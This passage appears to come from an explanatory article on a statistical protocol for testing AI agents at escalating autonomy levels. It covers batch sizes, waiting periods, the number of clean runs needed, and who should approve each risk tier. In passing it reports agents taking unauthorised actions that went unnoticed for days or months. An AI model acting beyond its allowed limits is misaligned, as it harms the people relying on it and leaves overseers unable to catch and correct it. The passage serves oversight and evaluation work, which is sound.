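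Growing batches are a good compromise. They take as long as batches of ten, but the evaluator usually detects a very unsafe level while the batches are still small. The last batch could produce 28 events, though at a 20% rate the evaluator would reach that batch only about once in a thousand tests. Without waiting, the whole protocol would take slightly less time than the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI announced in August 2026.

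A blocked action appears in the log immediately, so the waiting period is mainly for finding unauthorised actions that nothing blocked. A day might not be enough, since AISI took up to three days to notice its agents' behaviour. In that time, an evaluator doing 10-hour runs back to back would start about seven more, with 1.4 further events on average at a rate of 20% per run. In August, Anthropic found an incident that had happened in January. No practical waiting period would have covered seven months, so the evaluator has to search each batch's records for unauthorised actions before starting the next batch.

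### Which choices are statistical

| Choice | Value here | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable event rate | 5% | A value judgment about how much risk the results are worth |
| Confidence | 95% | A value judgment about how often a bad level may pass |
| Runs per level | 59 | Calculation, given the rate, the confidence and the number of events allowed |
| Events allowed | None | A value judgment between needless stops and extra runs |
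| Batch size | 1 to 59 | A value judgment between harm and delay, using calculated averages |
| Waiting period | 24 hours | Evidence about how late harm appears, and a value judgment about delay |
| Order of the levels, and the choice of precursor event | As above | Evidence about what leads to harm |

The 5% limit makes the arithmetic easy but would be far too loose for many dangers. The limit of 1 in 2,000 from the earlier catastrophe example would require about 6,000 clean runs at each level.

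Kaur shows how to use a value judgment to set the number of runs. Suppose the agent's event rate is either 1%, which the developer considers safe, or 5%, which it considers unsafe, and the two are equally likely at first. Fifty-nine clean runs, meaning runs without an event, are about 11 times as likely at 1% as at 5%, so after them the odds are about 11 to 1 that the agent is safe. Escalating is then the better choice only if escalating wrongly is less than 11 times as bad as stopping needlessly. A developer who considers it 100 times as bad needs 112 clean runs.

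Statistics can't determine the figure of 11 or 100, and the people who choose it may not be the ones harmed. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance who must approve each tier of risk and who can reverse a change. In this protocol, the evaluation team could approve levels 1 to 3 itself, while levels 4 and 5 would need approval from someone outside the team who doesn't benefit from a quick result.
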